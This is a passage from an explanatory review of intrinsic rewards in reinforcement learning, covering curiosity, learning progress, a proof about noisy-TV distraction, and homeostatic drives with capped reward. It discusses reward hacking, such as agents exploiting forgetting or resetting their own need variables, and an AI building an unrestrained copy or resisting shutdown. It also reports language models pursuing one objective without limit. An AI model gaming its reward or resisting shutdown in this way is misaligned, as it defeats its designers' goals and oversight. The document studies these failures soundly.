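In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes the quantity to maximise as "the steepness of the learning curve". White noise and a dark room should both earn no reward, since the model cannot improve on either. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* adds that an ideal controller would choose the actions with the greatest expected progress over the rest of its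 lifetime, given the limits of its own learning algorithm.

*Curiosity-Critic* writes the simplest version as

rⁱ = e(before the update) − e(after the update)

where e is the model's error on the latest transition, and both measurements use that same transition. The paper says that the reward for noise fades as training proceeds. Whether it does depends on how the model learns.

Suppose each update reduces the squared error on the latest example by a tenth, as in the corridor. Visits to the corridor then give rewards of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. At the TV, the model predicts 0.5 and image 1 appears. The update moves the prediction slightly toward 1, which reduces the error on that image from 0.25 to 0.225, so the agent gets a reward of 0.025. If image 0 comes next, the prediction moves back and the agent gets about the same reward again. Every reward is a tenth of what raw prediction error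 would give, so the TV still becomes more rewarding than the corridor after about fourteen visits to the corridor.

None of this improvement lasts, because the model adjusts to each image and the next one undoes the adjustment. The reward fades if the updates shrink over time, for example if the model's guess is the average of all the images so far. The reward also averages zero if the software scores the model only on observations it has not yet trained on.

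### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du take this second route in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which appeared in September 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks:

1. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The software records ε, the logarithm of its mean squared error.
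2. The *error model*, g, takes the same observation and action and estimates the log error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made.
3. The agent receives the difference as its reward.
4. At regular intervals, the software retrains the dynamics model on stored transitions and the error model on a short queue of recently recorded errors.

The reward in step 3 is

rⁱ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

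where oₜ is the current observation and aₜ the action. On the two-image TV, the old and new versions of the dynamics model both guess 0.5. The log error is about −1.39 for each, so the reward is zero. If the agent visits the corridor once between updates, its error falls by a tenth each time and the reward is −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

Hou, An and Du relate this reward to *information gain*, which measures how much new data change a model's probabilities for its own parameters. They prove that

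rⁱ ≥ (information gain)/c

for some positive constant c, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the log-likelihood of the data equals −c times the log error, plus a constant. Multiplying the reward by c then gives the log-likelihood under the best-fitting parameters minus its average over the parameters considered possible beforehand. The best fit is at least as good as the average fit after seeing the data, and the average beforehand is at most the log-probability of the data. Putting these together gives the inequality.

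The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that a larger gain earns a larger reward. With c = 1, an observation with an information gain of 1 could earn 5 while one with a gain of 2 earns only 3. The inequality guarantees a minimum reward for informative observations, but ruling out exploits would require limiting the reward for uninformative ones. The theorem also averages over many possible models, while the running system estimates the errors of one earlier network from recent data. Information gain is also an imperfect guide to exploration, as the next section explains.

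### How LPM performed

The simplest test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A signal that ignores noise should eventually reward both transitions equally. LPM did so from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping method needed about 400, and until then its rewards would have drawn an agent toward the random digits. EDT, a relative of episodic reachability that rewards distance in time from remembered states, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

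The next experiment used a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 states to visit and no task reward. Without noise, EDT visited the most states, 1,276, though the paper's averages imply that LPM visited about 1,269. LPM visited the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). These are averages over ten runs.

Hou, An and Du used MountainCar, a simulation of a car on a hill, and added a control that froze the car and returned random readings. They measured what percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited. The baselines included EME, a bonus based on the distance between successive states.

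| Signal | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but four of the six other signals did better without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied widely (67.0 ± 14.6, against 61.0 ± 5.0 for the ensemble).

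When agents were also rewarded for their game scores, LPM came first in four of six comparisons, which covered three Atari games, each with and without noise that the agent could trigger. In Space Invaders, LPM's score fell by 3.9 per cent when the noise was added, while the score of EME, the best method without noise, fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, against 50 million for RND. Overall, the case for LPM is strong where the agent can produce its own noise and much weaker otherwise.

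### What can still go wrong with learning progress

Progress is harder to measure than error, and only some of the resulting problems have been seen in experiments. The digit test showed that delay is a problem for the aleatoric correction. LPM has a shorter delay, during which it gives no reward because its queue of errors is not yet full. Noise in progress estimates is so far mainly a theoretical concern. Hou, An and Du prove that comparing the current model with a single earlier one, without averaging, can give a negative reward even when the model has gained information.

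Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, raise a more basic objection. Progress can be measured only after the system has done the learning, but an explorer has to decide beforehand where to direct its effort. An agent can try to predict its progress, but the correct prediction changes as it learns, and it is hard to tell which examples in a large batch produced an improvement.

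Computation is a smaller concern than it once seemed. In 2018, Burda and colleagues rejected progress measures partly because they required a lot of computation and were hard to scale. Hou, An and Du say LPM needs about as much computation as the aleatoric method and much less than an ensemble, though they give no timings. Savinov and colleagues found that episodic reachability made training 1.84 times slower than plain PPO.

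An agent might also keep its progress reward high by forgetting. *Curiosity-Critic* argues that a reward based only on the current transition gives the agent no reason to protect what its model has already learned. Suppose a visit to room A reduces the model's error there from 1 to 0.5 but overwrites some of what it learned about room B, raising the error there from 0.5 to 1. A visit to B does the reverse. An agent that alternates between the rooms earns 0.5 per visit forever, although the total error stays at 1.5. The reward doesn't include the losses because they always occur in the room the agent isn't visiting.

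*Curiosity-Critic* responds with a reward based on the model's error on every transition so far. Computing this directly would take too much compute, so the agent instead receives the model's current error minus a learned estimate of the noise. This works on the TV, where both values are about 0.25 and cancel out, but if the model forgets a room, its error there rises and the agent earns a high reward there again. LPM retrains on stored transitions, which should make forgetting less likely. None of the experiments described here tested whether agents learn to exploit forgetting.

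The possibility that agents will choose slow lessons is also supported only by argument, and it depends on the reward formula. If the reward is the plain fall in error and the model forgets nothing, a lesson that starts with an error of 1 can earn at most 1 in total, however long it takes, and discounting makes a fast lesson worth more. LPM uses the logarithm of the error, so a fall from 0.001 to 0.0009 earns as much as a fall from 1 to 0.9. In the idealised corridor, where the error falls by 10% at every update and never reaches zero, the agent would earn 0.105 per update forever, even after the improvements became too small to matter.

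Real models eventually stop improving, and LPM's reward faded in the digit test and, for a time, in Montezuma's Revenge. A direct test would offer an agent lessons of different lengths. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) already has a suitable set-up, in which the agent only chooses what to practise and the experimenters control difficulty and noise separately.

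## A proof that maximising curiosity can miss the most informative experience

The experiments in the previous section tested trained agents, so a poor result could come from the curiosity signal or from the learning algorithm. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues separated the two by studying the best policy under each reward, regardless of how an agent might learn it. They proved that, for several standard intrinsic rewards, an agent can maximise the reward and still miss the most informative experience available, so these failures come from the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

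### A machine with an alarm and a display

Most of the argument concerns one imaginary machine. Its alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings at all. At startup the agent has to choose between two permanent modes:

- *Inspection* tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off for good.
- *Play* keeps the display on but does not give the answer.

After startup, display readings alternate with alarm readings. The agent observes the alarm in both modes and cannot influence it. In play mode, the agent presses one of two buttons to set the digit on the display, and a fair coin toss sets the colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so the display is a noisy TV.

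The only unknown is which *world* the agent is in, meaning whether and when the alarm will ring. For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm reading, 1/8 that it rings at the second, and so on.

### Comparing policies by their records

Proving that inspecting is more informative than playing requires a definition of "more informative". Viteri and colleagues compare the records that policies leave behind, which list every action and observation. One policy explores at least as well as another if, in every possible world, a procedure can turn its records into what the other policy would have recorded there. The procedure may use random numbers, but it must be the same in every world because its input doesn't include which world is the real one.

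The inspecting agent's records pass this test against the playing agent's. Someone with the inspector's records can imitate a player's by copying the alarm readings, choosing button presses by the player's own rule and tossing a coin for each colour. The reverse does not work, because a player's records don't reveal the startup answer.

In symbols, let K(π, t) be the records of policy π after t steps. Their probabilities depend on the world Q. The error in reproducing a target T from records K is

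δ(K, T) = inf_G sup_Q d(G(K_Q), T_Q)

Here G is the reproduction procedure, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula takes the best procedure (inf) and judges it in the world where it does worst (sup). Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if

inf_t δ(K(π, t), K(ρ, n)) = 0 for every n

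So π may take longer than ρ, but it must eventually be able to match any finite stretch of ρ's records as closely as one likes. If π can match ρ in this way but ρ can't match π, then π *strictly dominates* ρ.

In practice, the definition means that replacing the real records with reproduced ones lowers the expected payoff by at most δ in any decision with finitely many options and payoffs between 0 and 1. This interpretation comes from statistical work of the 1950s and 1960s.

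### What an agent loses by playing

Suppose a policy inspects with probability s. How well can its records reproduce the result of an inspection?

For any time t, we can compare two worlds, one in which the alarm never rings and one in which it rings after t. If the agent chose to play, its records up to t have the same distribution in both worlds. The records can differ only in runs where it inspected, so the distance between their distributions in the two worlds is s. An inspection would always give different answers in the two worlds, so the distance between the distributions of answers is 1.

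Now suppose some procedure reproduces the inspection with an error of at most ε in each world. Processing records cannot make the two worlds easier to tell apart, so the reproduced answers are at most s apart. Going from the true answer in one world to the true answer in the other, by way of the two reproductions, gives

1 ≤ ε + s + ε

and therefore ε ≥ (1 − s)/2. A simple procedure achieves this minimum by copying the answer if the agent inspected and tossing a coin if it did not. An agent that always plays has an error of 1/2, no better than guessing, while one that inspects with probability 0.6 has an error of 0.2. Waiting longer does not help, because for every t there is a world in which the alarm rings later still.

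### Why surprise, counts and control all favour the display

The surprise reward in the proof is surprisal in bits, −log₂ p. The startup reading consists of a random colour and either the answer, after inspection, or a random digit, after play. Each of the four possible combinations has probability 1/4 in either mode, so the reading earns two bits whether it contains the answer the agent needed or a meaningless digit.

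From then on, play earns more. Each display reading gives one bit for the coin toss, and the agent gets none of these bits once the display is off. With a discount factor of 0.99, these bits alone add up to about 50. The alarm also surprises an agent that played more, because that agent knows less about it. The first alarm reading is worth 0.81 bits on average to an agent that played and 0.5 to one that inspected. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every discount factor below 1, the best policies are exactly those that never inspect, so making the agent more patient does not help.

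Researchers had noticed the attraction earlier. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which look for observations that are improbable under their model, from information-seeking agents, which look for changes in their beliefs. It credits *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) with the finding that noise distracts entropy-seeking agents. In an interview the same year, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that his own 2011 agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The 2026 proof adds a description of every optimal policy on one machine and a figure for how much each policy loses.

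The count bonus in the proof is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same reading. After an inspection, almost every reading is the same blank, so the bonus shrinks. The display keeps producing several different readings, so their counts grow more slowly and the bonus shrinks more slowly. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects gets a total bonus of at most 16.6, while an agent that always presses the second button gets at least 19.5, whichever way the coin lands. For any run of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection. Over an unlimited run, this preference disappears, but only because every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average bonus per step of zero.

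*Empowerment* is a reward for control. Belikov defines it as the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the next state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over the action probabilities, and s in this formula is the current state. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is two bits. On the alarm machine, it is one bit when the final reading comes from a live display, because the button then determines the digit, and zero otherwise. If an agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step. This is the same expression as the error derived above, so as the agent's evidence gets worse, its score rises by the same amount as the error.

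Filtering out noise would not fix this last failure, because the coin toss contributes nothing to empowerment. The agent stays for the digit, which it controls completely. More generally, Belikov writes that such an agent can remain in a small area with many states to switch between.

Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in separate small examples. In one, the agent is rewarded for visiting a wide spread of states. It can take a test that reveals an unknown bit by moving the agent to one of two end states, or it can move to one of the two at random. In any given world the test always leads to the same end state, while the random move spreads the agent's visits over both. Every optimal policy therefore moves at random and never learns the bit.

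### When small steps earn more than a full answer

The natural fix is to reward changes in belief instead of surprise. Orseau and colleagues designed an agent of this kind for worlds with chance events, and showed that it does not mistake noise for information. The display on the alarm machine never changes the agent's beliefs about the alarm, so watching it brings no reward. Viteri and colleagues studied four ways of measuring a change in belief, and all four lead the agent to inspect for any discount factor below 1.

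Two of the four fail in another example. An agent faces 16 equally likely worlds, each labelled with a four-bit string. One startup action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only the first three, one at a time. Without discounting, the expected totals are as follows.

| What the reward adds up at each update | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained, in bits | 4 | 3 |
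| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square root of probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The last row is easy to check. When the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other 15 worlds together lose the same amount, so the total change is 15/8. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, a total change of 1. Three such steps earn 3, although they leave the agent unsure which of two worlds is the true one.

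Absolute changes in belief can add up to a large total even if the final beliefs are close to the initial ones, just as a long walk can end near its start. Information and Brier rewards, like the potentials described earlier, add up on average to the difference between a score for the final beliefs and the same score for the initial ones. At any discount factor from 0.9 upwards, the Hellinger and absolute rewards still favour the three-bit route, and an agent that takes it can only ever guess the fourth bit.

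The 2013 paper proves that its agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, but this guarantee covers only actions still open to the agent, so it does not rule out such a loss. After the three-bit route, no action reveals the fourth bit. The agent can then predict everything that could still happen without knowing that bit, which it could have learned at the start.

Compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of rewarding improvement, is harder to judge. Viteri and colleagues consider two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit, the other shows a coin toss, and every later reading repeats the first. If the designer fixes the compressor before anyone decides which button does which, both wirings give the records the same overall probabilities and each policy the same reward. Some best policy therefore presses the wrong button under one of the wirings. This does not prove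 that every best policy fails, and the question remains open for a compressor that receives a description of the possible worlds.

### Which objectives pass

Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent's initial beliefs give each of them some probability, a policy that strictly dominates another always earns more total undiscounted information gain. The same is true of the Brier reward.

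The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. If that probability is a, and a reproduction procedure has an average error of e across all worlds, then the procedure's error in any single world is at most e/a. A small enough average error therefore guarantees a small worst-case error. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability, and the guarantee can fail.

The objective fails on the alarm machine because it does not distinguish inspecting from playing. The initial uncertainty is two bits, and both policies gain two bits in total. An inspecting agent gains one bit at startup and the other from the alarm, while a playing agent gains both from the alarm. After ten silent alarm readings, the player gives a future ring a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and this continues to fall. The player's worst-case error is still 1/2, because for any given time there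 are worlds where the alarm rings later.

Some infinite collections of worlds do pass, if the initial uncertainty is finite, every world has positive probability and the collection is *compact*. Roughly, compactness means that a sequence of worlds cannot approach a limit outside the collection. The collection of alarm worlds is not compact, because as the ring moves further into the future, the worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and the collection does not include that world.

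Discounting restores the preference for inspection, since the inspecting agent gets its first bit sooner. But it can also make an agent settle for less information overall. Suppose one option reveals a bit immediately and nothing afterwards, while another reveals nothing for 100 steps and then reveals both that bit and a second one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 1 and the second about 0.73, so the agent takes the first. Designers nearly always use discounting, so the theorem for undiscounted information does not cover most practical agents.

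Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, whatever the collection of worlds:

J(π) = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼℓⱼ(π)

The score is based on a list of target experiments that together can detect any improvement. For the j-th target, ℓⱼ is the error that remains however long the policy π collects data, and wⱼ is a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. On the alarm machine, the policies with the highest score are exactly those that always inspect.

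Even this score cannot make an agent explore everything if the environment makes that impossible. If there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, a policy that reads the first with probability s, and the second otherwise, has an error of (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second. Reducing one error increases the other, and the weights only determine the trade-off between them.

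No general algorithm can compute such a score either. The argument uses an agent that can wait or reveal a hidden bit, with a policy built from an arbitrary computer program. At each turn the policy runs the program for a few more steps, and it reveals the bit only if the program stops. If the program stops, the policy eventually learns as much as one that reveals the bit immediately, so it must get the same score. If the program never stops, the policy gets the lower score of waiting forever. An algorithm that could evaluate every policy accurately would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The score may still be computable in restricted cases.

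### What happened in 22 small planning problems

Viteri and colleagues tested whether scoring reproducibility helps over short periods by computing policies for 22 collections of four or eight worlds. Each policy had three steps to gather evidence. One new objective minimised the average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step plans. They then measured each policy's largest error across 32,768 four-step plans, none of which they had used to choose the policy.

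The new objective had a lower error than the Brier reward in 18 collections, an equal error in two and a higher error in two. In a second, less favourable comparison, the researchers fixed one policy from the new objective in each collection and looked for a rival that earned at least as much Brier reward while minimising the largest three-step error instead of the average. The rival did better on the four-step test in 15 collections and worse in six. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's records could exactly reproduce the other's, so most of these wins were trade-offs rather than clear improvements.

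The new objectives did better with more steps. With five steps, the objective that minimised the largest error matched all six reference policies to within 0.02 in 16 collections, compared with 10 for Brier, 8 for information gain and 5 for the count bonus. With four steps, Brier was ahead, with 6 collections against 4.

These results are weak evidence for a new practical reward. The researchers designed the analysis after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark on ten collections had produced five ties with Brier, five losses and no wins. That benchmark used different scoring, but its results did not meet the success criterion the researchers had set in advance.

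### How far the theorem reaches

Some of the failures on the alarm machine are more serious than others. Total information fails only if policies are judged by their worst world, because a player with the assumed beliefs eventually becomes almost certain of the truth. Surprise, counts and empowerment fail even without that standard. If a single hidden bit that only inspection reveals replaces the alarm, the display still earns more than inspection under all three rewards, so the player never learns the bit. A player maximising total information would inspect.

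All of the machines are artificial, and the choice at startup is irreversible. An agent that could switch modes later might learn the answer and still collect reward from the display. The proofs establish that the choice with the most reward can fail to provide the most evidence, but they don't establish how often this happens in environments that engineers care about. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the mathematical results, but it cannot check whether each formula matches the method as practitioners use it.

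Optimal policies also don't describe trained agents. An agent in training makes many unplanned choices, and some of them would be inspections. If the world stays the same between runs, the agent could learn the answer from those inspections even if its final policy never inspects.

Curiosity does better in experiments with trained agents. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, curiosity-based rewards did best as a group, and a plain prediction-error reward did particularly well in the survival game Craftax. Prediction error is closely related to the surprise reward that fails on the alarm machine. The two findings are compatible because surprise is a useful guide wherever most surprising things are also worth learning about, and Keller and colleagues did not set out to test agents on endless noise.

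Rewards for control, the family that includes empowerment, were among the signals that did no better there than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect this is because these rewards depend on estimates of mutual information that work poorly on images, so the result may not support the theorem. They also found that no single reward was best across all environments, so a reward that does well on one set of tasks still needs testing on the next.

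## How homeostatic drives pay, and why the total is capped

An agent on the alarm machine can gain at most two bits of information on average, however long it runs, because it starts with only two bits of uncertainty. Homeostatic drives have a similar limit. They reward an agent for relieving simulated needs, and the total reward in an episode cannot exceed the needs the agent started with. Some researchers therefore expect agents with such drives to behave more safely.

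### Reward as relief

*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) defines reward as the relief of a need, an idea from the drive-reduction theory that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943. This definition connects reinforcement learning, which explains how an animal could learn to collect rewards but takes the rewards themselves as given, with theories of homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar. Those theories explain what an animal has to keep stable, but not how it learns where to find food.

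In their model, the animal's internal state H is a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h* that is best for the animal. A need is the gap between a quantity and its set point. The drive combines all the needs into one number:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the constants n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

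rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

A hungry animal gets a positive reward from eating because food brings its blood sugar closer to the set point. Eating past the set point raises the drive again, so the reward becomes negative.

Metoyer used a simple version in which needs run from 0 to 1, every set point is 0, and the drive is the sum of the squared needs (n = 2, m = 1). Because of the squaring, the same reduction in a need gives more reward when the need is greater. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.09, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.03. This fits experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which hungrier rats worked harder for food.

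### Why the total is capped

Let D₀ be the drive at the start of an episode and D_T the drive after the last of its T steps. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. Since the drive cannot be negative, no policy can get a total reward above D₀. Metoyer points out that this cap also holds for an agent that can reset its needs, because a reset only makes the next drive zero. Metoyer's agents had three needs that each started at 0.5, so the cap was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per episode.

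With a single need that starts at 0.5, an agent could relieve it, wait for it to grow back and relieve it again:

| Event | Need afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 0 |
| First relief | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regrowth | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second relief | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |

Each relief after the first only recovers the reward lost during regrowth. If the designer instead gave a fixed bonus of 0.25 for each relief and subtracted nothing for regrowth, the agent's total reward would be 0.5 after two reliefs and 25 after a hundred.

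Adding even a small fixed bonus to the drive-based reward removes the cap on the total. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) model overeating by giving very tasty food an extra reward T that does not depend on hunger. With a squared drive, this has the same effect on eating as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the food's nutritional content. A simulated animal that started out hungry ate until it was above its true set point and stayed there. Becoming hungry again cancels the reward for relieving hunger but not the bonus, so each cycle of eating and getting hungry adds a net T to the total.

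### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, each drive between the first and the last still appears twice, but the two terms no longer cancel exactly. The reward for reaching Dₜ subtracts γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ, and the reward for leaving it adds back only γᵗDₜ. The return is therefore

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives. The cap is still D₀. With γ = 0.9, the cycle in the table earns 0.2275 instead of 0.25, because the agent now loses a little by letting the need grow back.

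This is essentially how Keramati and Gutkin prove their main result. If γ is below 1 and the animal ends at its set point, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations, so seeking reward and maintaining physiological stability are the same objective.

The result fails without discounting, because total reward then depends only on the starting and final drives. An animal that nearly starves and recovers at the last moment receives as much total reward as one that is never hungry. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to remain stable. But this conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in the drive. If an animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, it would have a reason to keep the drive low even without discounting.

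The condition about ending at the set point matters for artificial agents because their episodes can end away from it. In an episode of 20 steps with γ = 0.99, the drive at the final step has 83 per cent of the weight. An agent could neglect its needs for most of the episode and lose little reward if it relieved them at the end.

### Where the theory stands

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the development of the theory, which one of them helped to create. They still present the equivalence as its central result and repeat that it requires discounting. They also mention a link to potential-based reward shaping, the remedy for farming described earlier. Without discounting, the homeostatic reward is exactly a shaping bonus with −D as the potential. With discounting, it is that bonus minus a penalty at each step of (1 − γ) times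 the drive, or 1 per cent of the drive if γ is 0.99. Apart from the effect of where an episode ends, this penalty is the agent's only incentive to keep its needs low.

A good policy can also raise the drive for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear an infection. Keramati and Gutkin discuss animals that received a warning cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The model reproduces this because an agent that expects a large deviation can get more reward by accepting a small one first. An observer who saw only the rising drive might wrongly conclude that the agent was failing to regulate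 itself.

Most studies so far have used agents that learn by trial and error without an explicit model of their body or surroundings. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of regulating their needs. How an agent should explore while keeping several needs under control is still an open problem. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the theory to social settings, with agents that receive the same kind of reward and can, in some conditions, sense a partner's needs.

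### The argument that bounded drives are safer

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents grid worlds in which agents lose points for having too much food or water as well as too little, so agents that maximise their intake do badly. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

Pihlakas's 2025 essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* gives a longer version of the argument. An AI with a target of 100 paperclips can stop once it has made them, while one that maximises paperclips never has enough. An agent that has met its targets also has little reason to resist a shutdown or a new target. If it has several needs, a surplus in one does not make up for a shortage in another, so it has to divide its effort between them.

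If the drive is a single squared need between 0 and 1, it also stays between 0 and 1, so the best and worst policies differ by at most 1 in the return they get from it. A task worth 10 would outweigh anything the agent could gain or lose through the drive. The margin can be much smaller in practice, as in Metoyer's DoorKey task, where success earned at most 1 and the drive was capped at 0.75. When needs grew fastest, they rose so much on the way to the goal that the shortest route earned no more than the cap on 35 of the 200 sampled layouts. On those layouts, a route with one extra drop and re-grab of the key still earned more.

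But limiting an agent's reward does not limit its activity. Pihlakas acknowledges in the essay that a need can be bounded at any one time and still return every day. Under the homeostatic formula, an agent with such a need gains no net reward by continuing to relieve it but loses reward if it stops, so it has a reason to keep securing supplies indefinitely.

A commenter on the essay objected that an agent with modest aims might build a second agent without that restraint. For example, an agent content with its 100 paperclips could still set a tireless copy of itself to guard them if this took almost no resources. Pihlakas replied that such a copy would take some resources, and that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training is unlikely to produce stable restraint at all. It predicts "something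 like a surface patch" that would not last as developers pushed the system towards harder problems. Neither objection rests on an experiment, but both challenge the safety argument's assumption that restraint will last in the agent and in anything it builds.

Some evidence suggests that bounded objectives do not guarantee bounded behaviour. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple management tasks of 100 steps each. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target by choosing how much to add. It earned 1 point for each unit added, but lost 110 points at every step where the level was 11 units above the target. Some runs went well throughout. In others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then ignored targets or pursued one objective without limit, even though this lost them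 points. Both models are now old, each had only ten runs, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs. The models were also following written instructions, so the result is weak evidence about agents trained on a homeostatic reward.

### What the cap leaves open

The cap limits an agent's total reward from its drive but not how the agent gets it, because the sum contains only the drive's values. If the warehouse robot's hunger is 0.5 and its drive is the square of its hunger, it gets a reward of 0.25 whether it recharges fully or runs a command that resets the hunger variable to zero. Keramati and Gutkin show that an agent that discounts future rewards looks for the shortest path to its set point. If the agent can reset the variable, that path is usually the reset.

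Pihlakas writes that specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in an objective) "should not be possible" in the benchmarks because of how they combine and limit the scores. That is plausible for overeating or for neglecting one need in favour of another, but it assumes that agents cannot alter the readings themselves. Pihlakas and Kuriakose state this assumption for their own tasks, where a model can change its internal readings only through its ordinary actions. The next section describes agents that could reset their readings and failed at their task despite the cap.

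Whether the total is capped can also depend on where the designer sets the reward's zero point. A robot that earns 1 − h at every step, where h is its hunger, can collect unlimited reward if it runs forever, while one that earns −h can never have a total above zero. In episodes of fixed length, though, the two totals differ only by a constant, so they rank every policy in the same order, and a policy such as parking at the charger is best under both or neither.

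Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a design with a penalty of this second kind. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, and the review applies the idea to machines that monitor quantities such as energy, temperature and uncertainty. The agent's reward is

r = r_task − λc

where c measures how far these quantities are outside their preferred ranges and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Candia-Rivera suggests that task success may then be unable to compensate for severe internal instability. The formula does not ensure this, since a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

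The review, published in April, warns that internal regulatory signals can become "unintended optimization targets". An agent might improve its internal measurements while doing its task worse or harming the user. One of its examples is an assistant for people with dementia that estimates the user's confusion and simplifies or postpones a task when it expects confusion to rise. Such an assistant could keep its estimate low by ending difficult conversations early. Candia-Rivera separately lists premature withdrawal and excessive caution among the possible failures.

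The review proposes four safeguards:

- Designers should tie internal variables to external rules and task requirements.
- They should bound the drives.
- They should separate the variables that monitor the agent from the policy that chooses its actions.
- They should audit the system for reward hacking.

A homeostatic reward already satisfies the second safeguard, which does not prevent a reset. The third would address the problem more directly, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, in which the internal variables enter the reward and influence which actions the agent chooses. Candia-Rivera describes the framework as conceptual and not yet fully validated, and the review includes no test of the safeguards.

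## Experiments with an action that resets the agent's needs

If an agent can earn a reward of at most 0.75 from relieving its needs, repeatedly resetting them should not be worthwhile. In experiments published in November 2026, Metoyer tested whether this limit protects a standard learner by giving PPO agents an action that set all their needs to zero. Nearly all of these agents failed to learn tasks that agents without the action usually learned, even though finishing the task would have earned them more reward.

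### Two tasks and three needs

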